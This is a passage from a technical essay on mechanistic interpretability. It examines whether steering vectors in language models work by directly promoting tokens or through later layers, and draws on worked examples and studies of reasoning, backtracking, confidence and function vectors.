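change in logit(t) = α(w_t · v)/r′ + (w_t · Δ)/r′ + (r/r′ − 1) · logit(t)

The term with v is the direct effect, which is proportional to the dot product that the logit lens computes. The term with Δ is the indirect effect, which depends on how later layers respond to v and can have any size or sign, whatever the angle between v and w_t. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the logit lens cannot measure the indirect effect.

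The remaining term comes from normalization, which multiplies every original logit by the same factor, r/r′. If steering makes the final state longer, the gaps between the original logits shrink and the probabilities flatten. This rescaling alone can't change the order of the tokens. To check whether ignoring normalization distorts logit-lens results, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) changed only the direct path from a component to the logits and measured the real logits. These differed from the lens results only in magnitude. A strong steering vector could change the factor more than those edits did.

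A vector added after the last layer has Δ = 0 because no layers follow. Its effect on the next-token probabilities then depends only on its dot products with the w_t and the rescaling, so alignment there is how the vector works. At any earlier layer, alignment gives only one term of the sum. Sinii and colleagues saw such a difference between the last layer and earlier ones in Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors trained at most earlier layers shifted the final state in similar directions, while the last-layer vector shifted it in a different one.

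The direct route also exists only at the position where we add the vector. If we steer only the prompt, the vector must go through attention to reach the logits at later positions, so its whole effect there is indirect.

For a small push, we can combine both routes into one expression:

change in logit(t) ≈ α v · ∇logit(t)

The gradient ∇logit(t) lists how fast the logit changes with each entry of the state at the steered layer. Gupta (2026), in *The Depth of Deception Steering*, a theoretical manuscript, gives a split that amounts to

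∇logit(t) = ũ_t + Mᵀ ũ_t

Here ũ_t is w_t/r minus its component along the final state, because normalization cancels any change that only lengthens or shortens that state. The matrix M describes how the later layers' combined output responds to a small change at the steered layer. The gradient is the direction that raises the token's logit fastest. After the last layer, M is zero and the gradient is ũ_t. At earlier layers, the gradient varies from prompt to prompt and need not be close to the unembedding vector.

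This approximation requires that the steering vector be small, but effective steering vectors, such as those of Shih and colleagues, can be far larger than the change in the model's own activations between prompts.

### An example in three dimensions

Consider an example without normalization, where α = 1, the target token's unembedding vector is u = (1, 0, 0), and the steering vector is v = (0.1, 0, 0.995). The length of v is almost exactly 1, and its cosine with u is 0.1. A unit after the steered layer reads the third coordinate of the state and writes twice its value along u.

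The direct effect on the target's logit is u · v = 0.1. The unit's input is 0.995 and it adds 1.99 along u, which is the indirect effect, so the total effect is 2.09. Removing the aligned component of v lowers the total by 0.1, or a little under 5%.

In a model with thousands of dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 would be many standard deviations above chance. A researcher could correctly report that v aligns with the target token's unembedding vector and raises the token's logit, but be wrong to conclude that the alignment explains the increase. The gradient in this example is (1, 0, 2), and its cosine with v is 0.93. The steering vector aligns much more closely with the direction the later unit reads than with the target token's unembedding vector.

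If we add a second unit in the same layer that reads the first coordinate and writes minus its value along u, it cancels the direct effect exactly. The vector's cosine with u is still 0.1, but the aligned component has no net effect.

| Vector added | Cosine with u | Direct effect | Total with one unit | Total with the cancelling unit too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector (0.1, 0, 0.995) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.09 | 1.99 |
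| Remainder (0, 0, 0.995) | 0 | 0 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Aligned component (0.1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Aligned component at full length (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows how the length of a component can mislead. With one unit, the aligned component at full length has about half the effect of the full vector, which makes the direct route look important even though it supplies under 5% of the steering vector's effect. With the cancelling unit, even a perfectly aligned vector has no effect.

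### What later layers do in real models

Real networks have indirect effects as lopsided as the one in the example. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing early layers changed the output a lot but had almost no direct effect, while for very late layers the effect was almost entirely direct. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) compared direct and total effects for 45 components that help DeepMind's Chinchilla model answer multiple-choice questions. The total effect followed the direct effect "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and one attention head had a large total effect that came mostly through other heads.

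Those studies removed or replaced parts of the model's own computation, whereas steering adds a vector to it. How much of that vector survives to the output depends heavily on the layer where it is added. Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that, in a 12-layer model built like GPT-2 small, a vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the output, while one added in the last third of the layers kept up to eight-tenths. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a single layer with the weights of a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) did not change what the model wrote. Probes at later layers showed that the change appeared at the steered layer and then faded within a few layers. It lasted to the output only when the researchers steered a range of layers.

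In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that some attention heads in a small 4-layer model cancel an earlier head's output. The output of one first-layer head stays in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads write the opposite and remove about 90% of it. When Janiak and colleagues stopped those six heads from reading the first-layer head's output, most of the erasure disappeared, so they were responding to it.

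The first head's output aligns with the unembedding vectors of " bottom" and some other tokens. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the head therefore appears to promote " bottom" over " top" under the standard calculation of direct effects. But its calculated effect is about the same when its input comes from unrelated text. The four other heads with the largest apparent contributions to each prediction lost much of their calculated effect in that test, as heads that use the prompt should. This was only one head in one small model, but it showed the same pattern that the cancelling unit produces in the example, with visible alignment to a token but no real contribution to predicting it.

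Cancellation may also be a routine part of how models work. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. It used the output matrix to identify internal directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, then tested their effects. One or two neurons in each model accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Many other directions with equally readable words had no effect on the verdict or worked against it.

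Ahmad and colleagues then changed the main neurons' signal by graded amounts and measured 81 later directions. Within the signal's natural range, 68 of them responded roughly linearly, like the units in the example. Of these, 52 opposed the main signal and 16 passed it on. That ratio may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers had selected these directions for their readable words. They could partly predict the strength of a response from the weights, but the relevant alignment was between the main neuron's output and the weights the later unit uses to read the residual stream. Across the four models combined, this alignment had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the measured strength.

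Something similar may explain why a steering vector can work without favoring a clear list of words. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), vectors at low and middle layers steered well although their scores were spread thinly over the vocabulary, while vectors at high layers favored more specific words and steered worse. Oskin warns more generally about reading the middle of a network through the output matrix. Scoring connected components with the unembedding vectors on one side and the receiving layer's coordinates on the other gave a correlation of −0.02, which looks like no connection. Using those coordinates on both sides gave +0.28.

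### Three claims about cause

"This vector works by promoting these words" can mix up three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Adding v changes the output | Steer on new prompts, and compare with no steering and with other vectors of the same length |
| Adding v changes the output by the direct route | Show that the effect persists when later layers can't respond, and disappears when only the direct contribution is missing |
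| The unsteered model uses this direction | Change the model's own activity along v by natural amounts, and show that later computation changes to match |

At the last layer, alignment is enough to predict a steering vector's effect on a token's logit, and the vector can act only through the direct route to the unembedding. At earlier layers, alignment does not establish what the effect will be or that it comes through the direct route. Alignment at any layer does not show that the unsteered model uses the direction, because we can add a vector that the model would not produce on its own.

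Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make similar distinctions using the example of refusal. If a hidden state predicts whether a model will refuse a request, this shows only that refusal can be read from that state. If changing the state leads to more refusals, this shows that the change increases refusals under the tested conditions, but not that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise treats steering along a refusal direction as causal evidence that may not reveal the whole mechanism.

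A steering effect establishes only the first claim in the table, though papers sometimes treat it as the test of whether a model uses a direction. *Line of Sight* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, argues that showing a model uses certain directions requires proof that they affect its output. That is a sensible minimum, since a probe can find directions that have no effect.

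A vector can steer a model even when most of it lies outside the dimensions known to control the model's next step. Shih and colleagues had already located 16 dimensions of a state-tracking model in which editing the state redirected the next step. They also steered this model with a function vector, which averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. The function vector produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for editing the state itself, but only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in those 16 dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that later layers may have converted the rest of the vector into the same state, but the vector did not write that state directly.

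### When the prompts cause the match

A difference of means can align with a word just because its prompts made that word likely to come next. If v comes from sad stories that stop where "tears" is likely, it carries both that prediction and the information that the story is sad, so roughly

v = s + p

where s carries the sadness and p the prediction, which supplies the alignment with "tears". Added to a new prompt, v may produce sadder text mainly because later layers read s, with p contributing very little. In that case the alignment and the steering effect have a common cause, the sad stories, and neither causes the other.

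Joshi and colleagues point out that a correlation between A and B is equally consistent with A causing B and with a third factor causing both. A higher z-score doesn't help distinguish the two, because it only rules out chance. A more useful test is to rebuild v from places in the stories where no sad word is likely to come next. If the new vector steers as well as the old one but no longer aligns with "tears", the original alignment was a by-product. If both the alignment and the steering effect disappear, that is some evidence for the direct route, though s might also be weaker at those places.

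### When steering is exactly a shift of logits

In the simplified model of *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, the construction prompts determine both the alignment and the effect. This model stores a freely chosen vector h_j for each context j and multiplies it by an output matrix W to get that context's logits, ℓ_j. If v is the average vector for a set of contexts P minus the average for a set N of equal size, then

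W(h_j + αv) = ℓ_j + α(average ℓ on P − average ℓ on N)

Steering therefore raises a token's logit by α times how much more P favored that token than N did. If the model has also learned its training data perfectly, M in the paper's reweighting factor exp(αM) is the token's average log-probability on P minus its average on N. The word-boosting reading is true in this model by construction, because the model has no normalization and no layers after the steered state, which makes Δ zero. The paper's main results also assume that each concept is a separate set of tokens and that each context contains tokens from only one concept, which the paper calls unrealistic.

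The theory predicts that, as steering gets stronger, most target tokens first become more likely and then less likely as a few others come to dominate. The paper finds this pattern in real models. This doesn't show that real steering works through the direct route, because the gradient formula, which combines the direct and indirect effects into one rate for each token, is also linear in α and gives the same kind of exponential reweighting. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* derives another linear shift, in the log-odds of one concept against another, by assuming that these log-odds are linear in the hidden state. This derivation doesn't separate the routes either.

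Another result in the steering-strength paper is more informative about the routes. The tokens that dominated under very strong steering tended to have extreme values of M when the steering was at the last layer, but generally not when it was at intermediate layers. The simplified model therefore seems to describe the last layer better than the intermediate layers, where people usually steer.

The direct effect dominates once α is large enough. Each layer of a transformer normalizes its input, so what the layer writes stays bounded as α increases, while αv keeps growing. The paper proves that the logits approach those of the normalized steering vector alone, whatever the prompt. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens under steering for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The lens list for a vector therefore correctly describes the effect of extreme steering, but at that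 strength the output no longer depends on the prompt.

### Experiments that separate the routes

Five tests help to tell the direct and indirect effects apart.

- Remove the aligned component and steer with the remainder. If the effect survives, it didn't need a direct push toward the chosen tokens. Gupta proposes reporting the remainder's effect as a fraction of the full vector's. A low fraction suggests the direct route but doesn't prove it, because later layers may also have been reading the aligned component.
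- Steer with the aligned component alone. At its original length, this shows what the component contributes. At the full vector's length, it shows what the direction could do with a stronger push. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* runs the test at both lengths, for the aligned component and for the remainder.
- Hold later layers fixed. Record what they write without steering and make them write the same thing with it, so that Δ is zero and only the direct effect and the rescaling remain. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses a partial version that fixes only where attention heads look. The reverse test lets all layers respond and then subtracts αv just before the final normalization, leaving the indirect effect.
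- Relabel the answers. If "A" meant yes and "B" meant no, swap them. A vector that promotes a letter will keep promoting the same letter, while a vector that changes the model's judgment should switch letters.
- Patch in a natural state. Activation patching copies a hidden state from a run that shows the behavior into one that doesn't, which tests whether the model's own state at that place has the effect of the steering vector.

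Steering at a layer can change a model's answers even when patching in the model's own natural state at that layer hardly does. Shih and colleagues took prompts with scrambled examples of a task, such as translation into Spanish, and patched them by replacing the state at the last token with the state from a prompt with correct examples. In two settings, patching the steered layer alone gave less than 2% of the gain from patching that layer and every later one, while steering vectors at that layer gave 54% and 82% of this gain.

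A single removal or patch can also mislead if later components compensate for it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) calls this self-repair and measures it by subtracting the change in a component's direct effect from the change in the logit. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much self-repair comes from responses that were already present before the intervention, so a series of graded changes is more informative than one removal.

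### No vector avoids the whole vocabulary

It might seem cleaner to remove alignment with every token and see whether steering still works. This is impossible if the unembedding vectors span the space, meaning that every vector is a weighted sum of them. Suppose v has a zero dot product with every u_t, and write v = Σ c_t u_t. Then

v · v = Σ c_t (u_t · v) = 0

so v has zero length. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 unembedding vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and Gupta argues that output matrices of this shape span the space in practice. A push along the final state itself has no direct effect despite its nonzero dot products, because normalization cancels it. But that direction changes with every prompt.

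"Steering without alignment" can therefore only mean steering without alignment to the chosen tokens. If we remove the components along "grief" and "tears", the remainder may still directly promote "mourning", or words in another language. Gupta suggests measuring how much the remainder promotes tokens outside the chosen set and repeating the test with different sets. Choosing a very large set wouldn't solve the problem, because removing 4,096 independent unembedding vectors from a Llama 2 7B steering vector would leave nothing, and removing a few thousand could destroy the steering by deleting most of the vector. Removing the same number of random directions would show how much of the lost steering is due to deletion alone.

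### Different vectors with the same effect

The one-unit version of the three-dimensional example also shows that different vectors can raise the target's logit by the same amount. Adding (−0.1, 0, 0.05) to v gives (0, 0, 1.045), which is orthogonal to u. The unit doubles the new vector's third coordinate and raises the target's logit by 2.09, the same increase as with v. So we can't infer from the increase in the target's logit whether the steering vector aligned with u.

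Other tokens might reveal the difference, since the two vectors leave different final states. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, consider changes that no token would reveal. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of all the logits at the steered layer. If J v₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect on every logit. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, which gives infinitely many equivalent steering vectors. They can have very different cosines with the target tokens.

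The argument assumes that steering is weak enough for the linear approximation, and that the rank of J is smaller than the number of dimensions, so that a suitable v₀ exists. For the vectors to be equivalent on all prompts, the same v₀ must also work for every prompt, even though J varies. These are strong conditions because, when the unembedding vectors span the space, v₀ will usually have a direct effect on some tokens, which later layers must cancel exactly. Directions with a small effect on every logit are more plausible than directions with no effect on any.

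Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and scored the resulting text with classifiers. The scores barely changed, with average differences of about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. Two sentiment vectors in Llama had a cosine of −0.54 but gave scores only 0.19 standard deviations apart. The two vectors might have similar effects, or neither might have changed the sentiment much.

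The logits did change. For formality in Qwen, steering moved them by a distance of 44, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 41. So these experiments support a weaker conclusion than the proof does, that quite different vectors can give text with similar trait scores even when they affect the model's predictions differently. The researchers estimated the number of ineffective directions from how hidden states varied over 200 prompts, and did not check that J is zero in those directions.

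## Two reasoning vectors: one that promotes words and one that does not

Two studies from 2025 steered models on reasoning problems and compared their vectors with the unembedding matrix. In the first, a vector trained to raise math scores worked mostly by making the model start its answer with "To". In the second, a vector from layer 10 made a model reconsider its work and write "Wait" more often, although the vector hardly aligned with the unembedding vector for "Wait".

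### Training a vector with rewards

Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors with reinforcement learning instead of building them from contrasting prompts. They froze every parameter of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, added a vector to the residual stream after one layer, and trained only that vector. The model attempts each math problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training changes the vector to make the better attempts more likely. This procedure does not target particular words, so if the vector ends up aligned with a token, it is because the alignment, or something that comes with it, increased the reward.

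They trained a separate vector for each layer and tested each one on six math benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent. With sampling, the model draws each token at random according to its probability, and with greedy decoding it always takes the most likely token. Layer numbers start at 0, so Qwen's last layer is 27 and Llama's is 31.

| Setup | Qwen, sampling | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampling | Llama, greedy |
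|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Vector at the next-to-last layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Best single layer | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Retraining the whole model | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

With sampling, adding a vector at every layer of Qwen (about 100,000 numbers in total) works almost as well as retraining all 7 billion parameters. The best single vectors come from the middle of the network. Pairing Qwen's layer-25 vector with the layer-14 or layer-16 vector nearly matches the full set, so late and middle vectors probably help in somewhat different ways.

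### The last layer: a push toward "To"

The last-layer vector can act only by the direct route. In Qwen, the token it promotes most is "To", with a dot product of 42.5 and a cosine of 0.37. A random vector's highest cosine with any token's unembedding vector would be only about 0.07. Half of the top ten tokens are versions of "to", and the others include "So" and "For".

Sinii and colleagues computed the 42.5 without the final normalization, so it is not the increase in the token's logit. A logit increase of 42.5 would multiply the odds of "To" against an unaffected token by more than a billion billion, and the model would write almost nothing but "To".

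The vector had most of its effect on a single token, "To" at the start of the answer. When the researchers compared probabilities with and without the vector on 256 problems, this token had the largest increases. They had added the same vector at every position, but raising a logit changes a token's probability much more when the token is already fairly likely. For example, adding 3 to the logit raises a probability of 10% to about 69%, but a probability of 0.001% only to about 0.02%.

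They then removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points with both sampling and greedy decoding, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Most of the gain therefore requires no change to the model's internal state beyond the one caused by the extra word. The rest may come from the vector acting at later positions or promoting other tokens.

It is less clear why "To" helps so much. An answer that begins with "To" probably continues with something like "To solve this problem, we need to" and then works through the steps. If so, the vector improves reasoning by boosting one word, which changes how the model continues. Better reasoning under steering would then not be evidence against word boosting.

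Llama's last-layer vector shows the same pattern, but more weakly. It aligns best with "final", with a cosine of 0.12, followed by "Step" with 0.11. Its largest effect is on "Step" as the first token. With sampling, putting "Step" in the prompt raised accuracy from 11.7% to 13.4%, while the vector raised it to 14.7%. With greedy decoding, the word did better, reaching 22.4% against the vector's 21.6%. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector keeps acting at later positions, where it does harm. In both models, alignment could be used to identify the word that the vector promotes, but not to determine whether promoting that word would be useful.

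### One layer earlier

A vector added one layer earlier passes through one more layer, which applies attention and then a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Sinii and colleagues added the trained vector at different points in this layer.

- Skipping the layer means adding the vector after it, which leaves only the direct effect. Accuracy fell, but the vector still helped. In Llama it did about as well as the vector trained for the last layer.
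- Skipping attention means adding the vector between attention and the feed-forward network. This kept more than half of the gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama.
- Patching means also giving the vector to one part of one attention head. A head uses queries and keys to choose which positions to read, and values to determine what it copies from them. In Qwen, adding the vector to the values of a single head, on top of the skip-attention setup, restored the full effect. Adding it to the queries or keys of any one head did little.

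So the vector doesn't seem to work by changing where the model looks. A short calculation shows what it does to the values. Suppose that a head reads position j with weight a_j, the weights add up to 1, and the matrix W turns a state into what the head writes. If we add v at every position and ignore normalization, the head writes

Σ a_j W(h_j + v) = Σ a_j W h_j + W v

The extra term W v is the same whichever tokens the head attends to. Attention therefore adds one more constant vector to the residual stream, and training a vector directly after attention should be able to learn the sum. In Qwen, such a vector reached 38.8%, slightly more than the original vector's 36.9%. In Llama, it reached 19.9%, compared with 20.1% for the original, although no single head accounted for the remaining gap.

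Sinii and colleagues conclude that the vector acts both directly on the logits and through the feed-forward network, and that the feed-forward network contributes most. The evidence for both routes is good, but the ranking is less certain. When attention is skipped, the vector still acts directly on the logits, so the remaining gain comes from both routes together. The feed-forward network's share is only the difference between that gain and the gain that remains when the whole layer is skipped.

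The greedy results also make that share look smaller. In Qwen, the next-to-last-layer vector beats the last-layer one by 7.5 points with sampling but by only 0.9 with greedy decoding. Perhaps the extra layer mainly concentrates probability on good tokens, which matters when the model samples. This would fit the paper's explanation for a similar pattern at other layers, that a single vector can't easily make the model's predictions certain enough.

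Much of this vector's visible effect is still on words. It promotes "To" at the start of paragraphs, favors "calculations" over "solution", and makes newlines and the symbols that begin Python comments more likely. Sinii and colleagues suggest that replacing "solution" may keep the model from finishing too early. Some of these boosts may be indirect, since part of the vector's effect passes through the feed-forward network.

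The direct route is also harder to use from some layers than from others. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen reached only about 21%, well below the last-layer vector. In principle, the last-layer solution could have worked at these layers too, since the residual stream carries the vectors forward. Either training did not find this solution or later layers interfered with it. The researchers traced the problem to the normalization at the input of layer 25, and adding the vector just after this step largely fixed it.

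### A vector that makes a model backtrack

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its much larger R1 model. Unlike the original Llama model, it often backtracks, abandoning one approach to a problem and trying another. It often starts with "Wait" when it does this. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for a vector that triggers backtracking.

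They had the distilled model solve 300 problems and used GPT-4o to label the sentences where it backtracked. They computed their vector as a difference of means, subtracting the average state over the whole set from the average state near those sentences. The best vectors came from layer 10 and a window 8 to 13 tokens *before* the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. These vectors worked better than ones from the backtracking itself.

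The window reduces the chance that the prompts themselves caused a match. At positions eight or more tokens before "Wait", some other word comes next, so the vector is much less likely to contain a prediction of "Wait".

To measure what remained, Ward and colleagues defined a backtracking score:

s(v) = average of u_t · v over all tokens t that contain "wait" or "but"

They also built a second vector by running the original Llama on the same texts and recording its states at the same places. Its cosine with the distilled model's vector was about 0.74, and it steered the distilled model about as well. At layer 10, this base-derived vector had no significant positive score. Vectors from later layers scored higher but were worse at causing backtracking. If the vectors worked by directly promoting "wait" and "but", we would expect those with higher scores to be better at causing it.

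### Matches with words already read

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* also reports similarities layer by layer, for vectors that steer backtracking and other reasoning behaviors. It gives each steering vector's largest cosine similarity with any unembedding vector and with any embedding vector. In the same distilled Llama, steering vectors from the first layers closely matched some embedding vectors. In a distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the similarities were more even across layers.

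An embedding represents a token that the model has read, so this early match need not favor any word in the output. The match probably comes from how the paper built its vectors. Each is an average over up to the first ten tokens of each labeled passage and the token just before it. For backtracking, those tokens would often include "Wait" itself, and early states still resemble the embeddings of the tokens they came from. Llama has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so a vector can match a token in one without matching it in the other.

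Partly because of this match, the paper avoided the early layers and steered Llama at layer 12, close to the layer that worked best for Ward and colleagues. Its choice of layer is therefore not independent evidence that token-like vectors steer badly. The largest cosine also doesn't identify the token, so a high value could come from a word unrelated to backtracking.

### The same vector in the original model

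When Ward and colleagues steered the original Llama, neither vector made it backtrack. This is hard to explain if the vectors only boost words. The other model has the same architecture and began as a copy of the original Llama. Ward and colleagues also calculated backtracking scores with both models' output matrices. A vector that directly promoted "Wait" should therefore promote it by a similar amount in either model.

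The effect depends on something the extra training changed, most likely in the layers after layer 10. Ward and colleagues propose an explanation that fits the computational reading: the original model already represents a more abstract concept along this direction, and reasoning training led later layers to use that concept as a cue for backtracking.

The failure in the original model is, on its own, limited evidence against a direct push on "Wait". That model may give "Wait" such a low probability that it stays very unlikely after the same push, like the token that went from 0.001% to 0.02%. But the failure and the low backtracking score together make a direct push an unlikely explanation.

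### What the low score leaves open

The score measures only the direct effect of the layer-10 vector, not how the 21 later layers respond to it. Reasoning training could have changed one of those layers so that it detects this direction and adds the unembedding vector of "Wait". The original vector would then have a score near zero and no effect in the original Llama, but in the reasoning model it would still work mainly by boosting one word.

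Something close to this is possible in the same model. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, broke down the states at layer 15 into 32,768 features, each with its own direction. They estimated how much each feature contributes to the probability of "wait" by multiplying how active it is by the effect of its direction on that probability:

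contribution ≈ activation × (v · ∇p(wait))

This estimate includes direct and indirect effects. When the researchers steered with the features that contributed most, many quickly produced text like "WaitWait...", and steering in the opposite direction made "wait" disappear. Their best guess is that these features simply promote the word. They did not compare the features with unembedding vectors, so we can't tell how much of the effect was direct.

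Features at the other end of the list made "wait" less likely, but some of them still made the model return to an earlier approach or start over. A model can therefore reconsider its work without writing "wait", and repeating the word doesn't mean it is reconsidering anything. These examples come from steering on a single problem, so they don't show how often either happens.

Ward and colleagues also measured success by counting words. Their main measure was the share of words in the output that were "wait" or "hmm". This measure would rise if the model were rethinking its approach, but it would also rise if later layers only turned the vector into a boost for "wait". The score covers "wait" and "but", not "hmm", so a vector that directly promoted "hmm" could score zero and still raise the main measure.

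The researchers checked the keyword count against GPT-4o's labels. Without steering, GPT-4o labeled about 63% of the sentences flagged by the keyword as backtracking. At the strongest steering this fell to 48%, so at least by GPT-4o's standard, strong steering produced more instances of "wait" without backtracking. When the researchers read the flagged sentences themselves, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking, and some of the disagreement came from GPT-4o giving backtracking other labels, such as uncertainty. The keyword count is therefore a usable measure of backtracking, but it can't distinguish an increase in backtracking from an increase in the word alone.

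Adding random noise to the model's states also raised the count of "Wait". The text stayed coherent and seemed to backtrack more, though this was only the researchers' informal impression. A model trained to reconsider may do so whenever something disturbs its states. The layer-10 vector had a clearly larger effect than noise, so disturbance doesn't explain all of its effect, but comparing the vector with no steering overstates how much of the effect is specific to its direction.

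The score can understate the vector's alignment with "wait" and "but" because it averages over every token that *contains* either word, which would include tokens such as "button" and "distribution". Suppose that 200 tokens qualify but only 10 are forms of "wait" and "but", and that the vector has a dot product of 2 with each of those 10 and zero with the rest. The average would be only 0.1. The higher scores at later layers show that the measure can detect some alignment, but separate results for "Wait", compared with those of other steering vectors, would be more convincing.

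It is also unclear how much the unsteered model relies on this direction. Ward and colleagues found that it was densely active throughout ordinary reasoning. The model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent and sometimes carried on when it was present. They suspect it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

### Nearly perpendicular vectors with similar effects

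A newer paper, *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026), compares a vector that favors backtracking words with one that doesn't, in the same models. It studies the points where a model states an answer and could stop. The three models, each with about 32 billion parameters, reached such a point about eight times per problem on average, even though about 87% of their solutions contained only one distinct answer.

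Both vectors are differences of means. The commitment vector is the average state at a model's last statement of its answer minus the average at earlier statements. Words like "Wait" and "But" follow the earlier statements more than half the time and almost never follow the last one, so this vector should partly encode whether such a word comes next. The confidence vector comes from asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and is the average state for high ratings minus the average for low ones. These states were recorded just before the model gave its rating, when the next token was a digit and not "Wait".

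Under the logit lens, the reversed commitment vector favored "However" and "But". In Olmo 3, one of the three models, the forward direction favored the start of its end-of-reasoning marker. Olmo's confidence vector favored "flawless" and "perfected" in one direction and "questionable" and "controversial" in the other. Around the layers where the confidence vector worked best, the cosine similarity between the commitment and confidence vectors averaged only 0.028.

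Cheng and colleagues then added each vector at the last token of an answer statement and measured the probability that a backtracking word would come next. They also tested how much each vector could change the model's stated confidence. The table gives the difference between steering in one direction and in the other.

| Model | Backtracking words, commitment vector | Backtracking words, confidence vector | Stated confidence, commitment vector | Stated confidence, confidence vector |
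|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 55.6 points | 58.5 points | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.1 points | 64.5 points | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.4 points | 74.4 points | 0.6 | 6.1 |

The two vectors affected backtracking words about equally, but only the confidence vector changed stated confidence much. The researchers also built a third vector directly from states where a backtracking word was likely or unlikely. It controlled those words best but also had little effect on stated confidence. So the confidence vector represents more than how likely the next word is to be a backtracking word.

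The layers where each vector worked are consistent with different routes to the backtracking words. The commitment vector kept its effect on these words through the final layers, as we would expect if it promoted them directly. The confidence vector worked best in the middle layers and weakened toward the end, which suggests that it needs later layers to turn low confidence into "Wait" or "But". Cheng and colleagues did not hold later layers fixed or remove the aligned component, so this pattern is only indirect evidence of the routes.

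Steering also had effects beyond the next word. Steering continuously toward confidence after an early answer shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average and removed about four further statements of the answer. Steering the other way added 2,511 tokens and almost five statements. Accuracy changed little. These effects are better evidence of a change in behavior than a count of "wait", but the commitment vector changed response length by similar amounts. As with "To" in Qwen, favoring certain words at the right moment may be enough to change how the model continues.

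The confidence vector's role without steering is less certain than its effect when used for steering. In Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, unsteered states with a larger component along the vector tended to occur where the model stopped. Cheng and colleagues found no such correlation in the distilled Qwen, even though steering with the vector worked there too.

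## Function vectors: steering toward a task without naming the answer

If we show a language model a few pairs such as "big, small" and "hot, cold", followed by the word "early", it will usually answer "late". A function vector is a steering vector that replaces the examples. When we add it to the model's residual stream, the model often gives the opposite of "early" without seeing any example pairs.

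Function vectors are hard to explain as word-boosting, because the right answer changes with the input. A fixed vector can't produce both "late" and "small" by promoting one target word, but it could promote a whole class of answers. A vector for naming capitals might raise the scores of all capital cities, and a model that has just read "France" may already score Paris above the others. Alternatively, the vector may make later layers carry out the task.

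### Extracting a task from examples

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds its vectors from the outputs of attention heads. The researchers gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, prompts with ten worked examples and averaged each head's output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, which hid the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts. Some heads raised the probability of the right answer much more than others. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads that raised it most, out of 448.

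Adding this vector at layer 9 of 28 raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, with no examples in the prompt. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the model answers correctly when given ten examples. The choice of heads mattered, since adding an average of GPT-J's whole residual stream instead raised accuracy to only 9.5%.

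*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and two other steering methods on up to 36 models. Success varied widely from model to model, and many models did not improve at all.

### What a fixed boost could achieve

Suppose that a vector only adds a fixed boost b_t to the logit of each token t. Write ℓ(t | x) for the unsteered logit of t after input x, and leave normalization aside. To prefer "small" after "big" and "big" after "small", the model needs

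ℓ(small | big) + b_small > ℓ(big | big) + b_big

ℓ(big | small) + b_big > ℓ(small | small) + b_small

Adding the two lines cancels the boosts:

ℓ(small | big) + ℓ(big | small) > ℓ(big | big) + ℓ(small | small)

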